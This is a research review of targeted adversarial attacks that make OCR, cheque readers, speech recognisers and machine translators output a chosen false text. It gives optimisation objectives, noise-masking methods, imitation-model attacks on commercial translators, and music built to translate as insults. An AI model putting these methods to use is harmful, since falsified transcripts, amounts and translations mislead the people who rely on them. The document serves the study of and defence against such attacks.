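The second email is an invitation signed by Terry, who will be in Washington on May 19–21. Terry asks Clinton to say a few words at a dinner on "Tuesday, May 19" and offers to stop by "for 5 minutes". After the attack, Tesseract read the dinner date as "Thursday, May 21", the length of the visit as 50 minutes and the signature as Jerry.

Song and Shmatikov chose the new date with some care. If May 19 is a Tuesday, then May 21 is a Thursday, and it still falls within the writer's stay. They point out that "Thursday, May 18" would have given the change away, because the day and the date would disagree. With a consistent replacement, nothing in the wording suggests an error. A sentence limits which verbs are plausible in it, but it seldom favours one date, surname or sum of money over another. Only the image or some outside record, such as Clinton's diary, could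 show that the dinner was on Tuesday. (Fifty minutes is a long time to say hello, so that change is slightly weaker.)

Some documents give the same information twice to guard against misreading. A cheque shows its amount in figures and in words, and two independent mistakes are unlikely to agree. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) reports an attack on cheque-reading software licensed from companies that supply major US banks. The attack counted as successful only if the software read the same wrong amount in both places. It succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques, or 17.1%. The software read one cheque for $401 as $701, with at least 80% confidence in both the figures and the words.

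The rate is far below what Song and Shmatikov reached with single words, but the attackers had to produce two matching errors in a commercial product. They had an advantage that many OCR customers lack, because the software reported its confidence in each reading.

### Hiding the change in a watermark

Printed pages are hard to alter discreetly because they are mostly blank, and noise that would be invisible in a photograph of a forest looks like dirt on white paper. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, avoid this by confining the perturbation to the shape of a watermark, which readers are used to ignoring.

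They worked with Chinese, where changing a single character can reverse a sentence's meaning. They collected 691 pairs of characters with opposite meanings and similar shapes, measuring similarity by the number of strokes, a traditional code for looking up characters by shape, and the difference between the character images. They then found 158 sentences in the *People's Daily* newspaper in which they could swap one character without breaking the grammar. They attacked a CTC recogniser whose parameters they had, and also ran Tesseract on the finished images without adapting them to it. The table gives the percentage of images for which each program returned the chosen text, and the percentage for which it returned any incorrect text.

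| Where the perturbation lies | Attacked model: chosen text | Attacked model: any error | Tesseract: chosen text | Tesseract: any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the whole image | 92.4 | 93.7 | 19.6 | 84.2 |
| Inside a watermark shape | 60.8 | 61.4 | 19.0 | 88.0 |
| Inside a watermark shape, darkening only | 52.5 | 53.2 | 19.6 | 88.6 |
| On top of a ready-made grey watermark | 55.1 | 71.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
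| Along the edges of the letters | 87.3 | 88.0 | 19.6 | 83.5 |

Images that fooled the attacked model usually produced the intended text, but most of Tesseract's errors did not match the target. The 19% or 20% that did match are still surprising, because Song and Shmatikov found no transfer between OCR programs. The figure is nearly the same for four very different perturbations, which suggests that it depends more on the sentences than on the attack. Perhaps about 30 of the 158 sentences contain a character that Tesseract easily mistakes for its opposite once any noise is added.

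Chen and Xu also processed the images before the attacked model read them. For the letter-edge attack, a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, reduced the share of images that produced the chosen text from 87.3% to 2.53%. The filter also damaged the print, so the share with any error rose to 96.84%, and nearly all of these images now produced errors other than the chosen text. Heavy JPEG compression did less damage but also removed less of the attack, and 56.33% of the images still produced the chosen text.

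Two of the demonstrations involve numbers. In one, a recogniser read the driving licence number NHL12506717 as NAL12505717. In the other, a watermark over a page of a listed Chinese company's annual report changed every revenue figure in the output.

Chen, Sun and Xu (2020), in *FAWA*, refined the method for English. They used a preliminary attack to find where the image is most sensitive and placed the watermark there, whereas the earlier study had always put it in the centre. Against Calamari-OCR, an open-source CTC recogniser, every attack in their main experiments produced the chosen text. They report that the watermark reduced the necessary perturbation by 60% and the number of rounds by 78%. The 60% figure evidently excludes the watermark itself, because the total change they report for watermarked images in a related test is much too small to include a grey word printed across the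 picture.

Their experiments used two kinds of target word. In one set, the target was a real word one letter away from the original, such as "hear" for "year" or "sort" for "short". In the other, it was a random dictionary word of the same length, so "tennis" became "amazon" and "This one did exactly that" became "Tale one did exactly that". The attack succeeded every time in both sets. An attacker with full access to a recogniser of this kind can apparently make it output almost any word, and whether the sentence will fool anyone depends on the word chosen.

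Substituting a word spelled very differently from the original requires a larger change to the image. For words in Arial without a watermark, replacing the whole word took an average squared change per pixel of 133.9, compared with about 30 to 43 for replacing one letter, 24.3 for inserting one and 19.2 for deleting one. Chen and colleagues explain that deletion requires the smallest change because a blurred letter tends to become a CTC blank and so disappears from the output. This helps an attacker when the opposite of a word is the same word minus a letter, as with "asymmetrical" and "symmetrical".

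Carefully chosen replacements can reverse the opinion in a film review. In the source, the reviewer calls the film one of the funniest they have seen, says the actor Rob Lowe is "at his best", wonders why the rating is so low, and recommends renting it. In the output, the film is one of the scariest, Lowe is "at his worst", the reviewer wonders why the rating is so high, and the film is "not definitely worth a rental". Changing "low" to "high" keeps the reviewer's complaint consistent with the new opinion. The NATO email had no such adjustment. "High" also shares no letters with "low", so Song and Shmatikov's rule about similar spelling saves effort but is not a strict requirement.

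Arbitrary errors needed no computation. An ordinary watermark, with no perturbation inside it, reduced Calamari's accuracy from 100% to between 53.1% and 76.8% in four fonts and to 6.6% in Courier. Courier has thin strokes, and 65% of its misread words came out too short. Thin letters are easy to damage, but the damage does not always produce the word the attacker wants, which may also explain why Courier was the easiest font for Chen and colleagues but gave Song and Shmatikov their lowest success rate.

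The attack depends heavily on where the watermark is placed. When Chen and colleagues moved it about ten pixels to the right of the letter they wanted to change, the attack needed 18 times as much change and 34 times as many rounds, and it succeeded less than half the time except in Courier. It still turned "parts" into "pants" and "broad" into "bread", so a letter's neighbours influence how the program reads it.

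### Words in photographs

Recognisers for signs and shopfronts have to cope with odd lettering and cluttered backgrounds, so they might be expected to tolerate noise better. In *What Machines See Is Not What They Get* (2020), Xu, Chen and colleagues attacked five of them: three CTC models and two small generative recognisers that output one character at a time.

The targeted attacks aimed to make the model output a string two substitutions away from the correct one. They succeeded on at least 99% of images for every model and dataset, so conditioning on earlier output gave no real protection against an attacker with the model's parameters. Targeted attacks took between 14 and 61 rounds on average, while untargeted ones took between 1 and 13 and generally changed the image less. In a few cases the untargeted attacks succeeded slightly less often, down to 92% for one CTC model. Since any targeted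 success would also count as an untargeted one, the lower rate must be due to how the researchers ran the optimisation, not the difficulty of the goal.

The published examples also differ in content. Untargeted attacks turned "open" into "openn", "food" into "foud" and "2003" into "2oo", though "cop" became "gop", which could pass for the nickname of the US Republican Party. Targeted attacks turned "food" into "fool", "ford" into "more" and "2000" into "2020". The researchers also deliberately made models output "cvpr" and "ieee", the initials of a computer vision conference and an engineering association, which would look like nonsense on a street sign.

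### Other programs, printers and scanners

Images that fool one recogniser often fail on another. Song and Shmatikov's examples did not work on GOCR or the older version of Tesseract, both of which cut a line into single characters before reading it. They also failed on OCRopus, whose network resembles the new Tesseract's, because OCRopus first turns every pixel pure black or white. That step erases nearly all of a faint grey perturbation. It does not stop every attack, because an attacker can design a perturbation for black-and-white images, as the title of the cheque study indicates.

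Xu and colleagues found that attacks partially transferred between their five models, with average success rates between 10% and 23%. They also submitted altered images to the Chinese company Baidu's commercial OCR service and report success rates of 20.9% to 26.7%. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper gives no error rate for Baidu on the clean photographs, some of which would have been difficult to read anyway. It is also unclear whether Baidu had to output the chosen string for a "targeted" attack to count as a success. Of the four examples shown, only "wrappers" read as "wrapper" produced a real word, and the meaning barely changed. The others were "graphic" read as "9raphic", "logistic" as "ogistIC" and "books" as "OOKS".

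A perturbation must also be strong to survive printing and scanning, which blur the image, shift it and change its contrast. Song and Shmatikov optimised an image of "superiority" to work at several sizes and pushed the loss on "inferiority" very low, so that the model would be confident in the false word. When they printed the image on A4 paper and scanned it, Tesseract returned "inferiority". The altered image was visibly noisy, and its distance from the clean image was 14.3, about five times the distance in their purely digital examples.

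Tesseract would reject most images with that much noise, because it returns no text when it rates an image as poor quality. In a test on 500 images of single words, the rejection rate rose with the size of the perturbation. Even a small perturbation can cause a rejection, as with an altered image of "implicitly" at a distance of only 2.34, which is below the average for each of the 16 fonts. The attacker therefore needs a perturbation strong enough to survive the scanner but weak enough for Tesseract to accept, and Song and Shmatikov left open whether this is possible for more than a few words.

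According to the cheque study, an attacker depositing a cheque by phone could avoid paper altogether by feeding the banking app an image file in place of the camera's picture. An attacker could instead control the printer. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examines this case for voting, with adversarial marks printed on ballots, but acknowledges that its setup is not perfectly realistic. It studies programs that read voters' marks, so it offers little evidence about printed words.

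### Do the attacks carry over to current document readers?

The attacks that reliably produced a chosen word all date from 2018 to 2020 and worked on small recognisers. Many current systems read a whole page with a vision-language model, and most recent studies of these systems do not test whether an attack can reliably produce a chosen word.

The closest test is Sun and colleagues' attack on DeepSeek-OCR, which failed. Their program made small random changes to the page, compared each returned text with the text they wanted, and adjusted the image in whichever direction brought the two closer. It could submit each page at most 181 times. In one targeted run, the output shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters but never contained the requested phrase. When they tried to change single fields on Chinese pages, the output stayed exactly the same. Even the untargeted attack missed its strict threshold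 on all nine pages in the formal trial.

This is weak evidence that DeepSeek-OCR is safe. The trial was small and unfinished. The attackers saw only the returned text, whereas Song and Shmatikov could calculate the effect of every pixel. Sun and colleagues also saved each altered image as a JPEG before the model read it, and they note that compression can erase small changes. DeepSeek-OCR's parameters are public, so a white-box attack is possible, but Sun and colleagues have not yet run one.

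Other recent work disrupts current OCR systems without aiming to plant a meaning. Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, present a tool for teachers who want to stop students from pasting assignments into chatbots. It displays the text with altered spacing, some letters fainter than others, and stripes and specks on top, all of which a person can see. On nine university assignments, Tesseract's character error rate rose from 2.3% to 100%. The character error rate of GOT-OCR2, a generative model, rose only from 30.7% to 48.1%, and its word error rate fell slightly. On school reading passages, though, the same treatment raised GOT-OCR2's character error rate from 0.8% to 90.4%, so its apparent resistance on the assignments may have more to do with how badly it read them before the treatment.

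In *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen Tien and Le (2025) tested models that extract information from forms and receipts after an OCR program has read them. They shifted the boxes that mark where each word sits on the page, distorted the image and replaced characters at random. The most damaging combination lowered the standard accuracy score on one set of forms by 29.18%. Because the replacement characters were random, the score can't show whether any field ended up with a believable false value. Nguyen Tien and Le leave models that read directly from the image to future work. *Counterfeit Answers* (2025) attacks such models, but in question answering rather than transcription.

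A vision-language model's tendency to produce likely text could help or hinder an attacker. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* compared 15 systems on clearly printed pages in which some words had scrambled letters. Restoring the original spelling accounted for 58.63% of olmOCR-2's errors on those words, 27.35% of Qwen3.5-4B's, and none of those made by Gemini-3-Flash and the two traditional programs. A model that corrects "prbolem" might also complete a partly successful attack by correcting a misspelled result to the attacker's intended word, but it might not output "hired the barn" because the phrase is so unlikely.

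In the NATO email, however, "decrease" is nearly as likely as "increase". If a perturbation left the first two letters unclear, a model that relies on context could output either word, and the wrong one would read as fluently as the right one. Context would help even less with dates and amounts. This is a conjecture based on how such models behave without an attacker. None of these studies tests it by giving an attacker the parameters of a current document reader and trying to make the reader replace a word with its opposite.

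## Changing what a speech recogniser or translator says

Speech gives an attacker more places to hide a change than a mostly blank page does. One second of recorded speech commonly consists of 16,000 numbers, and an attacker can change each one slightly while the loud voice helps hide the changes. Even so, early attempts to make a recogniser output a chosen transcript had limited success, and the Houdini attack could only produce phrases that sounded like the original. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) removed that restriction for one recogniser, and later attacks on speech built on its method.

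### Turning any recording into any transcript

Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a CTC recogniser that divides each second of sound into 50 positions. They had the model's parameters. For a recording x and a chosen text t', they looked for the added noise δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · [−log p(t' | x + δ)], subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

The sum is the one Song and Shmatikov used for print, a penalty on the size of the change plus the weighted CTC loss on the false text. The new part is the limit τ on loudness, which Carlini and Wagner measure relative to the recording:

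dBₓ(δ) = 20 log₁₀(max |δᵢ|) − 20 log₁₀(max |xᵢ|)

The attack measures noise by comparing its highest peak with the highest peak of the recording, in decibels. At −20 dB the noise peak is a tenth as high as the recording's, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth. The attack starts with a high limit on the noise, lowers it each time it finds noise that works, and stops when it can't find any.

Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of people reading sentences aloud, with ten randomly drawn false transcripts for each. In every attempt, DeepSpeech's output matched the false transcript to the letter. The added noise averaged −31 dB, which puts its peak at about one thirty-fifth of the speech's, and 95% of the values lay between −15 and −45 dB. They compare the average to the difference between a quiet room and a person talking in it.

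Each extra character in the target text required about 0.1 dB more noise. Longer recordings were easier to convert, apparently because they contain more sounds and the attacker can silence the ones that don't fit. Noise below −45 dB was enough to make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing. Making it transcribe speech where there was none required louder noise, averaging −20 dB to produce a chosen sentence from a five-second clip of classical music. Filling all 50 positions per second with chosen letters, the most the model can output, required noise at −18 dB.

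A second version of the attack reduced the average noise level for speech to −38 dB. The ordinary CTC loss keeps raising the probability of every letter in the target, including letters that the model already outputs correctly, which adds unnecessary noise. The improved loss ignores a letter once it is the most likely one at its position. However, the attack was only reliable when DeepSpeech picked the single most likely symbol at each position. When the program compared several candidate transcripts instead, the output was often closer to the target than to the original transcript but did not match the target exactly.

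All these results depend on the model receiving the computed file unchanged. Random noise too faint to disturb the transcription of ordinary speech destroyed the planted text. Carlini and Wagner made the attack survive such noise by raising the distortion by about 10 dB, and survive MP3 compression by raising it by about 15 dB. None of their recordings worked when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone.

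### Hiding the noise under the voice

Quiet noise can still be audible, and the ear does not judge it by its highest peak. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used auditory masking instead, the effect by which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies impossible to hear. They cut the recording into short overlapping windows, found the dominant frequencies in each, and calculated a threshold θₓ(k) for every frequency k. Listeners should not notice added sound that stays below the threshold. The attack then minimises

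−log p(t' | x + δ) + α · averageₖ max(p_δ(k) − θₓ(k), 0)

where p_δ(k) is the power of the noise at frequency k. The second term is zero wherever the noise lies under the threshold, so the attacker can add a lot of energy where the voice covers it and almost none elsewhere. Qin and colleagues found it hard to satisfy both terms at once. They first looked for noise with a low peak that produced the target text, then dropped the limit on the peak and pushed the noise under the threshold. During this second stage, the program raised α whenever the attack was still working and lowered it whenever the attack failed.

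The attackers targeted Lingvo, a generative speech recogniser. They paired 1,000 audiobook recordings with 1,000 other sentences of similar length from the same collection, then altered each recording to make Lingvo output the paired sentence. It did so exactly in every case. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the clean recordings without error, with a word error rate of 4.47%. It reproduced the attackers' sentences more reliably than the speakers' own because the attackers could keep adjusting the audio until the output matched.

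Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online to listen through headphones and excluded three who failed simple control questions. The table compares the remaining listeners' answers for the masked noise and for noise made with Carlini and Wagner's method.

| | Clean recording | Carlini and Wagner's noise | Masked noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard background noise in a single recording | 19% | 66% | 23% |
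| Preferred the clean recording in a pair (guessing gives 50%) | – | 82% | 66% |
| Judged the recording identical to the clean one | 85% | 24% | 76% |

Someone who hears only the altered recording would have little reason to suspect it, though someone who can compare it with the original has a modest chance of noticing. The listeners answered questions about noise and naturalness but, unlike Liao and colleagues' volunteers, did not write down the words they heard. They could barely tell the two recordings apart, so they presumably heard the same sentence in both.

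Qin and colleagues found that simulated echoes stopped the attack from working. They simulated 100 test rooms of different sizes, with the loudspeaker and microphone in different places, and neither kind of noise ever produced the planted sentence. They then optimised the noise over 1,000 other simulated rooms so that it would work under many different echoes. This raised the success rate in the test rooms to 62.96%, or 64.64% with a looser limit on loudness, but every listener could hear the noise. Adding the masking step reduced the rate to 49.65%, and 83% of listeners still heard noise, compared with 6% for clean recordings in the same experiment. For about a fifth of the recordings, the researchers could not mask the noise and still have the attack work in eight randomly chosen training rooms, their test of reliability. The echoes also affected ordinary speech, and Lingvo transcribed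 only 31.37% of clean sentences perfectly in the simulated rooms. Qin and colleagues did not achieve the attack in a real room.

### Whole sentences and decisive words

Both studies measured whether an attacker can choose the output, without trying to make it believable. In *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019), Liu, Wan and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech using target sentences drawn at random from Common Voice. Their attack takes about four minutes per recording instead of an hour. In one example, the speaker says "this is no place for you", and the transcript reads "but finally the merchant appeared and asked the boy to shear four sheep". In another, a remark about ignoring people who waste one's time becomes a sentence about hundreds of people sleeping in the dark. Qin and colleagues turned a sentence about a woman's proper duties into one that begins "old will is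 a fine fellow".

These transcripts are fluent and false, so they count as meaning-changing outputs, but they may not mislead a reader. A mention of four sheep in the minutes of a budget meeting would stand out as much as "thanks for watching" does in a medical record. The altered NATO email was more dangerous because Tesseract returned nearly all of it correctly, including the names, dates and tone that made it recognisable. The equivalent in speech would be a long dictation in which a doctor says that a patient "can't" take penicillin and the transcript has "can".

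The evidence from speech is about replacing whole sentences. Changing one decisive word is formally a special case, in which the attacker copies the correct transcript, swaps the word, and uses the result as t'. The objective is the same as for any other target. The attacks made DeepSpeech and Lingvo return sentences unrelated to the recording, so it would be surprising if a one-word change failed. A small change may also need less noise, since Chen and colleagues found that replacing one printed letter took much less distortion than replacing a whole word.

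This is still an inference, and the weighted-sampling study gives a reason not to assume that small changes are quick. More than 55% of the computing time went into correcting the last three wrong letters, because by then only a few short stretches of the recording still needed to change. The attack saves time by giving those stretches extra weight. An attempt to turn "can't" into "can" starts only two characters from its goal, so it may begin in the slow stage. It must also leave every other word alone. That could affect the computing time more than the feasibility, but tests with random target sentences can't settle the question. They also don't show how an attacker would fare against a model that someone has secretly trained to reword what it hears, which would not require altering the recording.

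### Editing a sentence before translation

Software that translates written text takes letters or words as input, and an attacker cannot change a letter by one per cent. This rules out the methods used for images and sound in their simplest form. Inside the model, however, every letter or word has a numerical representation, and the attacker can calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in those numbers. If e represents the current word and e' a possible replacement, the effect of the swap is roughly

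(e' − e) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to e. The attacker ranks all the possible swaps by this estimate, tries out the best ones on the model, keeps the most effective, and starts again. The estimate is crude because replacing a word is a large jump, not a small step.

The other difficulty is that an edit may change the sentence's meaning. If someone changes the German word "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked) and the English translation contains "nude", the translation is correct. A translation is false only if it departs from the meaning of the text the translator received, so the edit must leave that meaning intact. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, use the "nackt" example to explain why they only allowed edits that produce a misspelling, never another word in the model's vocabulary.

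Ebrahimi and colleagues also describe an accident that shows what an attacker might aim for. In 2017, Facebook's translation system turned an Arabic phrase meaning "good morning" into "attack them", apparently because it confused two words that differ by one character, and the police arrested the man who had posted it. The researchers remark that "fish bicycle" would have been a much less harmful mistranslation.

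"On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation" compares three kinds of attack on models that read German, Czech and French talks letter by letter and write the English translation word by word. An untargeted attack makes the translation worse in any way. A "controlled" attack removes one word from the translation, such as "not" or "joked". A targeted attack replaces one word with another. The last two are scored against the original translation with only the chosen word changed, so an attack that also damages the rest of the sentence scores badly. This scoring comes closer to measuring a change in one decisive word than anything in the speech studies.

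Knowing the model helped the attacker little when the goal was untargeted. One computed insertion per word reduced the German model's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a human translation, from about 32 to 3.91, and one random insertion per word reduced it to 4.31. Computed edits worked far better than random ones for the other two goals. To remove a word from the translation of a German sentence, successful computed attacks changed an average of 1.9 characters, compared with 6.5 for successful random attacks.

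Replacing a word was much harder than removing one. Ebrahimi and colleagues made it easier by choosing the replacement that the model already ranked second most likely at that point. When they used the hundredth most likely word instead, the success rate fell by more than 90%. The attacker could therefore steer the translation towards words the model already ranked highly, but had little freedom to choose a particular false word.

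In their best-known example, misspelling "Psychotherapeut" as "Psy6hothearpeiut" changed "therapist" to "psychopath" in the English translation. A German reader can probably still work out the intended word, so this is close to a real change of meaning. The model was not very good even without the attack, which changed its translation of the man's occupation, violin maker, from "a wizard maker" to "a brick maker". In another example, replacing "Wettbewerb" with "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt" changed "competition" to "throwaway planet". Nobody could recover the original word from that string, so it has no correct translation.

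### When the attacker rewrites the source

In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) replaced whole words in the source text. One of their attacks requires certain keywords to appear in the translation, in any position. They motivate it with a hypothetical example, an English sentence about a policeman who helps protesters to keep order. Translating "helps" as "verhaftet" (arrests) instead of "hilft" would reverse the meaning. In the experiments, they picked the German keywords at random.

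The attack made the translation model, an English-German system that predates today's designs, produce one chosen keyword for 100% of the sentences, two for 91.0% and three for 69.6%. It replaced an average of 1.8, 4.0 and 5.3 source words, respectively. The test sentences were captions averaging 11.5 words, so a successful three-keyword attack replaced nearly half the words in a typical caption.

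The published examples suggest that many of these attacks succeeded by changing the meaning of the input rather than by causing a mistranslation. The attack changed "Two men wearing swim trunks jump in the air" to "Two men wearing dog Leon comes in the air" to get "Hund sitzt" (dog sits) into the German. The edited English mentions a dog, so a German translation that mentions one is at least partly correct. In a parallel experiment with a news summariser, the attack made "police arrest" appear in a summary about food shortages in North Korea by inserting "detectives" and "apprehended" into the article.

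Cheng and colleagues checked whether their edits had preserved the meaning of 500 news sentences by running the edited versions through a program that rates text as positive or negative. The rating changed for only 2.2% of them, but a sentence can keep its tone and lose its content, as when "swim trunks" becomes "dog". They also used a language model to measure how improbable the edited sentences were. For two keywords, however, this score rose from about 102 to 352 on one news collection, which means that the edits made the text much less natural.

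Michel and colleagues turned the requirement into a formula. They give the edited source a score from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the original, and they calculate the share of the translation's quality that the edit destroyed. The attack succeeds if the two add up to more than 1:

S = s_source + d_translation > 1

An edit must damage the translation more than it damages the source, so one that leaves 90% of the source intact has to reduce the translation's quality by more than 10%.

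The same kind of gradient attack changed the French sentence "Pourquoi faire cela ?" (Why do this?) differently under three sets of restrictions. With no restrictions, it replaced "Pourquoi" with "construisant" (building). When it could only use the ten words closest to the original in the model's own representation, it chose "interrogez" (interrogate). When it could only swap letters inside a word, it produced the typo "Puorquoi", which a French reader would still understand.

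Michel and colleagues report, for twelve combinations of model and language pair, how much of the source each attack preserves and how much of the translation's quality it destroys, on average. The two averages add up to more than 1 for swapped letters in all twelve combinations, for unrestricted replacements in only one, and for replacements from the closest ten words in none. For one French-English model, swapped letters preserved 88% of the source and destroyed 18% of the translation's quality, for a total of 1.06, while unrestricted replacements preserved 73% and destroyed 25%, for a total of 0.98. The unrestricted attack looks stronger if one considers only the translation. The similarity score for the source counts shared sequences of characters, so it favours typos, but people do read such typos without much trouble.

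The attacks were untargeted, and a lower quality score does not show whether the output was a plausible false statement or gibberish. The same is true of *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2019). It used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, to find edits that preserve meaning but lower a quality score such as BLEU.

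### Attacks on Google, Bing and Systran

Attackers do not have a commercial translator's parameters. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, got around this by building copies. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences to the translators run by Google, Bing and Systran, and trained their own models to reproduce the German translations. They estimate that the data for an English-German copy could cost as little as $10. The copies scored within 0.6 BLEU points of the originals on a standard news test. Wallace and colleagues then used the copies to compute edits to sentences and entered the edited sentences into the real services, where examples of every type of attack they tried still worked in April 2020.

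In the clearest case of a changed meaning in text translation, Google translated "Save me it's over 100°F" correctly, but when the attack changed the temperature to 102°F, the German read "Rette mich, es ist über 22°C", which is a comfortable 72°F. The edit barely changes the meaning of the English. The output is good German but gets the one important fact wrong, although a reader might wonder why anyone would need saving at that temperature. In another example, a small edit to the word "grey" in "I am feeling grey that HK decided to join China" made Systran replace "grau" (grey) with "froh" (happy). Google had made a similar error without an attacker in 2019, when it translated "sad" as "happy" in a sentence about Hong Kong becoming part of China.

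Some of the other attacks turn nonsense into readable text. Google translated the string "miei llll going ro tobobombier the Land" into the German for "I will bomb the country". The source means nothing, so the translation doesn't contradict it, but someone who sees only the German would read a threat.

In another attack, Wallace and colleagues used a string of odd fragments to make Bing's translator omit the string and everything after it. Bing translated a short biography of Donald Trump that ended with the string and "the secret code is HX532" into a normal German biography without the secret code. Such a translation can mislead even if every sentence in it is correct, because the reader can't tell that something is missing. The attack works only on people who don't look at the English text, where the string is obvious.

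### Giving a speech translator something else to say

Attacking speech translation avoids the main difficulty of attacking written text, because the input is sound and small changes to it can be hard to hear. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind the weighted-sampling attack) tested four versions of Seamless, Meta's family of multilingual models, and NVIDIA's Canary. All five models encode the speech and then write the translation token by token. Seamless can also speak the translation, using features produced by its text decoder, so an attack that controls the text should also control the spoken translation.

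The attackers had the models' parameters. They wanted the system to produce the same chosen sentence in whichever language the user had selected, so they added up the loss over several languages:

Σ_l Σ_m −log p(t'_{l,m} | x + δ, l, preceding tokens)

Here l indexes the languages, and t'_{l,m} is token m of the chosen sentence in language l. A setting ε limits the strength of the noise, which is confined to frequencies between 1 and 4 kHz.

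They paired two recordings in each of six languages with each of five target sentences, all insults or reproaches such as "You make me sick" and "Are you insane?". This gives 60 attempts for each output language. The table shows how many succeeded on the largest version of Seamless, with ε at its default of 0.1.

| Languages used to compute the noise | English | Mandarin | German | French | Italian | Spanish |
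|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52 | 19 | 27 | 30 | 14 | 22 |
| English, Mandarin | 58 | 59 | 37 | 39 | 34 | 35 |
| English, Mandarin, German | 58 | 56 | 58 | 53 | 49 | 51 |
| English, Mandarin, German, French | 58 | 57 | 56 | 57 | 53 | 55 |

The attack never used Italian or Spanish, yet successes in Italian rose from 14 to 53 and in Spanish from 22 to 55 as the researchers added other languages. Liu and colleagues explain that the model converts speech in any language into a shared representation of meaning and writes the translation from that. Noise computed for English alone can exploit quirks of English wording, but noise that has to work in four languages must come closer to the meaning itself. The language of the original recording made little difference, which fits this explanation.

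The wording of the target also mattered. Liu and colleagues had the model translate each sentence back and forth through several languages and noted which version came up most often. "Are you insane?" became "Are you crazy?", and "Shame on you" became "You should be ashamed". Using the most common versions as targets made the attack more effective, especially in languages the attack had not used.

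These figures are not comparable with the 100% rates for DeepSpeech and Lingvo, because a success did not require an exact match. Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 for six paraphrases of each target and scored how similar each was to the target. A translation counted as a success if it scored at least as high as the least similar paraphrase. Counting paraphrases makes sense for translation, but the threshold seems to have been low for some targets, so some successes were probably loose matches. In German, the noise computed for English alone succeeded in 27 of 60 attempts, but the average score for whether the output implied the target was only 0.12 across all 60. Even if every failure scored zero, the successes averaged no more than 0.27. By comparison, "You revolt me" scored 0.42 as a paraphrase of "You make me sick".

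Quieter noise worked less well. When ε dropped to 0.01, successes in English fell from 52 to 32 for noise computed on English alone, although computing it on all four languages raised them to 47. The other versions of Seamless gave similar results, with 49 to 57 successes at the default strength and 25 to 44 at the lower one. The default noise is probably easy to hear. On a standard computed measure of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5, recordings scored 1.41 at the default strength and 2.37 at the lower one. Twenty people also rated the recordings, and their ratings fell as the noise got stronger. Liu and colleagues conclude that most recordings at the default strength remained understandable, which is what matters for a change of meaning, but this is a weaker claim than the "imperceptible" in their abstract.

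Every target replaces the speaker's whole sentence, and the output after the attack had almost nothing in common with the original. "You make me sick" in the subtitles of a lecture would embarrass the speaker, and in a tense negotiation it might do real damage, but it would also prompt somebody to ask what the speaker had said. The study did not include less conspicuous changes, such as "we accept" for "we reject".

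### Music that translates as an insult

Liu and colleagues noticed that speech translators turn pure music into sentences, much as Whisper writes text for recordings without speech. Their second attack exploits this with a diffusion model, which generates music by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They adjusted the starting noise and the settings for chords and beat until the translator turned the finished piece into the sentence they had chosen. The attacker doesn't have to keep the changes small, because listeners have no original recording to compare the piece with. The same piece can also be reused in any number of videos.

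With ten target sentences and noise computed on four languages, the music succeeded on Seamless for nine or ten sentences in each of the six output languages, including the two the attack had not used. On Canary, which offers four languages, it succeeded for all ten in each. Techno, classical and orchestral pieces all worked. Unlike an attack that alters speech, this one produces a translation when nobody has spoken, and the attacker chooses what it says.

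Music was also the only variant that Liu and colleagues played through the air. They simulated echoes and overlapping speech while computing the pieces, then played them on ordinary loudspeakers to a microphone and a smartphone. For each attack they made six pieces and played them repeatedly, giving 60 tests per output language. Depending on the language and device, between 25 and 38 of the 60 succeeded on Seamless, and between 27 and 47 on Canary. Overall, about 56% succeeded. The room was small (4.37 by 2.35 metres) and the loudspeaker stood 50 centimetres from the microphone, so a conference hall would be a harder test. Replaying six pieces is also a less reliable way to estimate how often a new piece would work than testing 60 different ones. However, Liu and colleagues used real rooms and devices, while Qin and colleagues had only simulated them.

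Simple processing weakened both attacks. Storing the audio with only 8 bits per sample cut the speech attack's successes from 52 of 60 to 12, and reducing the sampling rate to 12 kHz cut them to 21. MP3 compression left 27, and a filter for high frequencies left 35. For music, the first two treatments reduced the successes from nine of ten to four. None of the treatments restored the speaker's words. After the 8-bit treatment, the translation's similarity to the original sentence was only 0.14, on a scale where unrelated sentences score between 0.05 and 0.09, so in most cases the audience would have received neither the insult nor what the speaker had said.

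## Why a chosen meaning is harder to produce than an arbitrary error

Simple processing, such as Liu and colleagues' 8-bit storage or Chen and Xu's median filter, often removed the attacker's chosen text without restoring the correct text. This is partly because far more possible outputs are wrong than match a particular false statement.

### Counting the outputs that would do

Suppose a scanned letter contains the line "The loan is due in May". The table lists some outputs that would satisfy attackers with different goals.

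| Goal | Outputs that count | Outputs that don't count |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | "Tha loan is due in May"; "loan loan loan loan"; an empty line; "The loan is due in July" | "The loan is due in May" |
| Any readable false statement | "The loan is due in July"; "The loan is not due in May"; "The loan was repaid in May" | "Tha loan is due in May"; an empty line |
| The exact text "The loan is due in July" | "The loan is due in July" | Everything else, including "The loan is due in June" |

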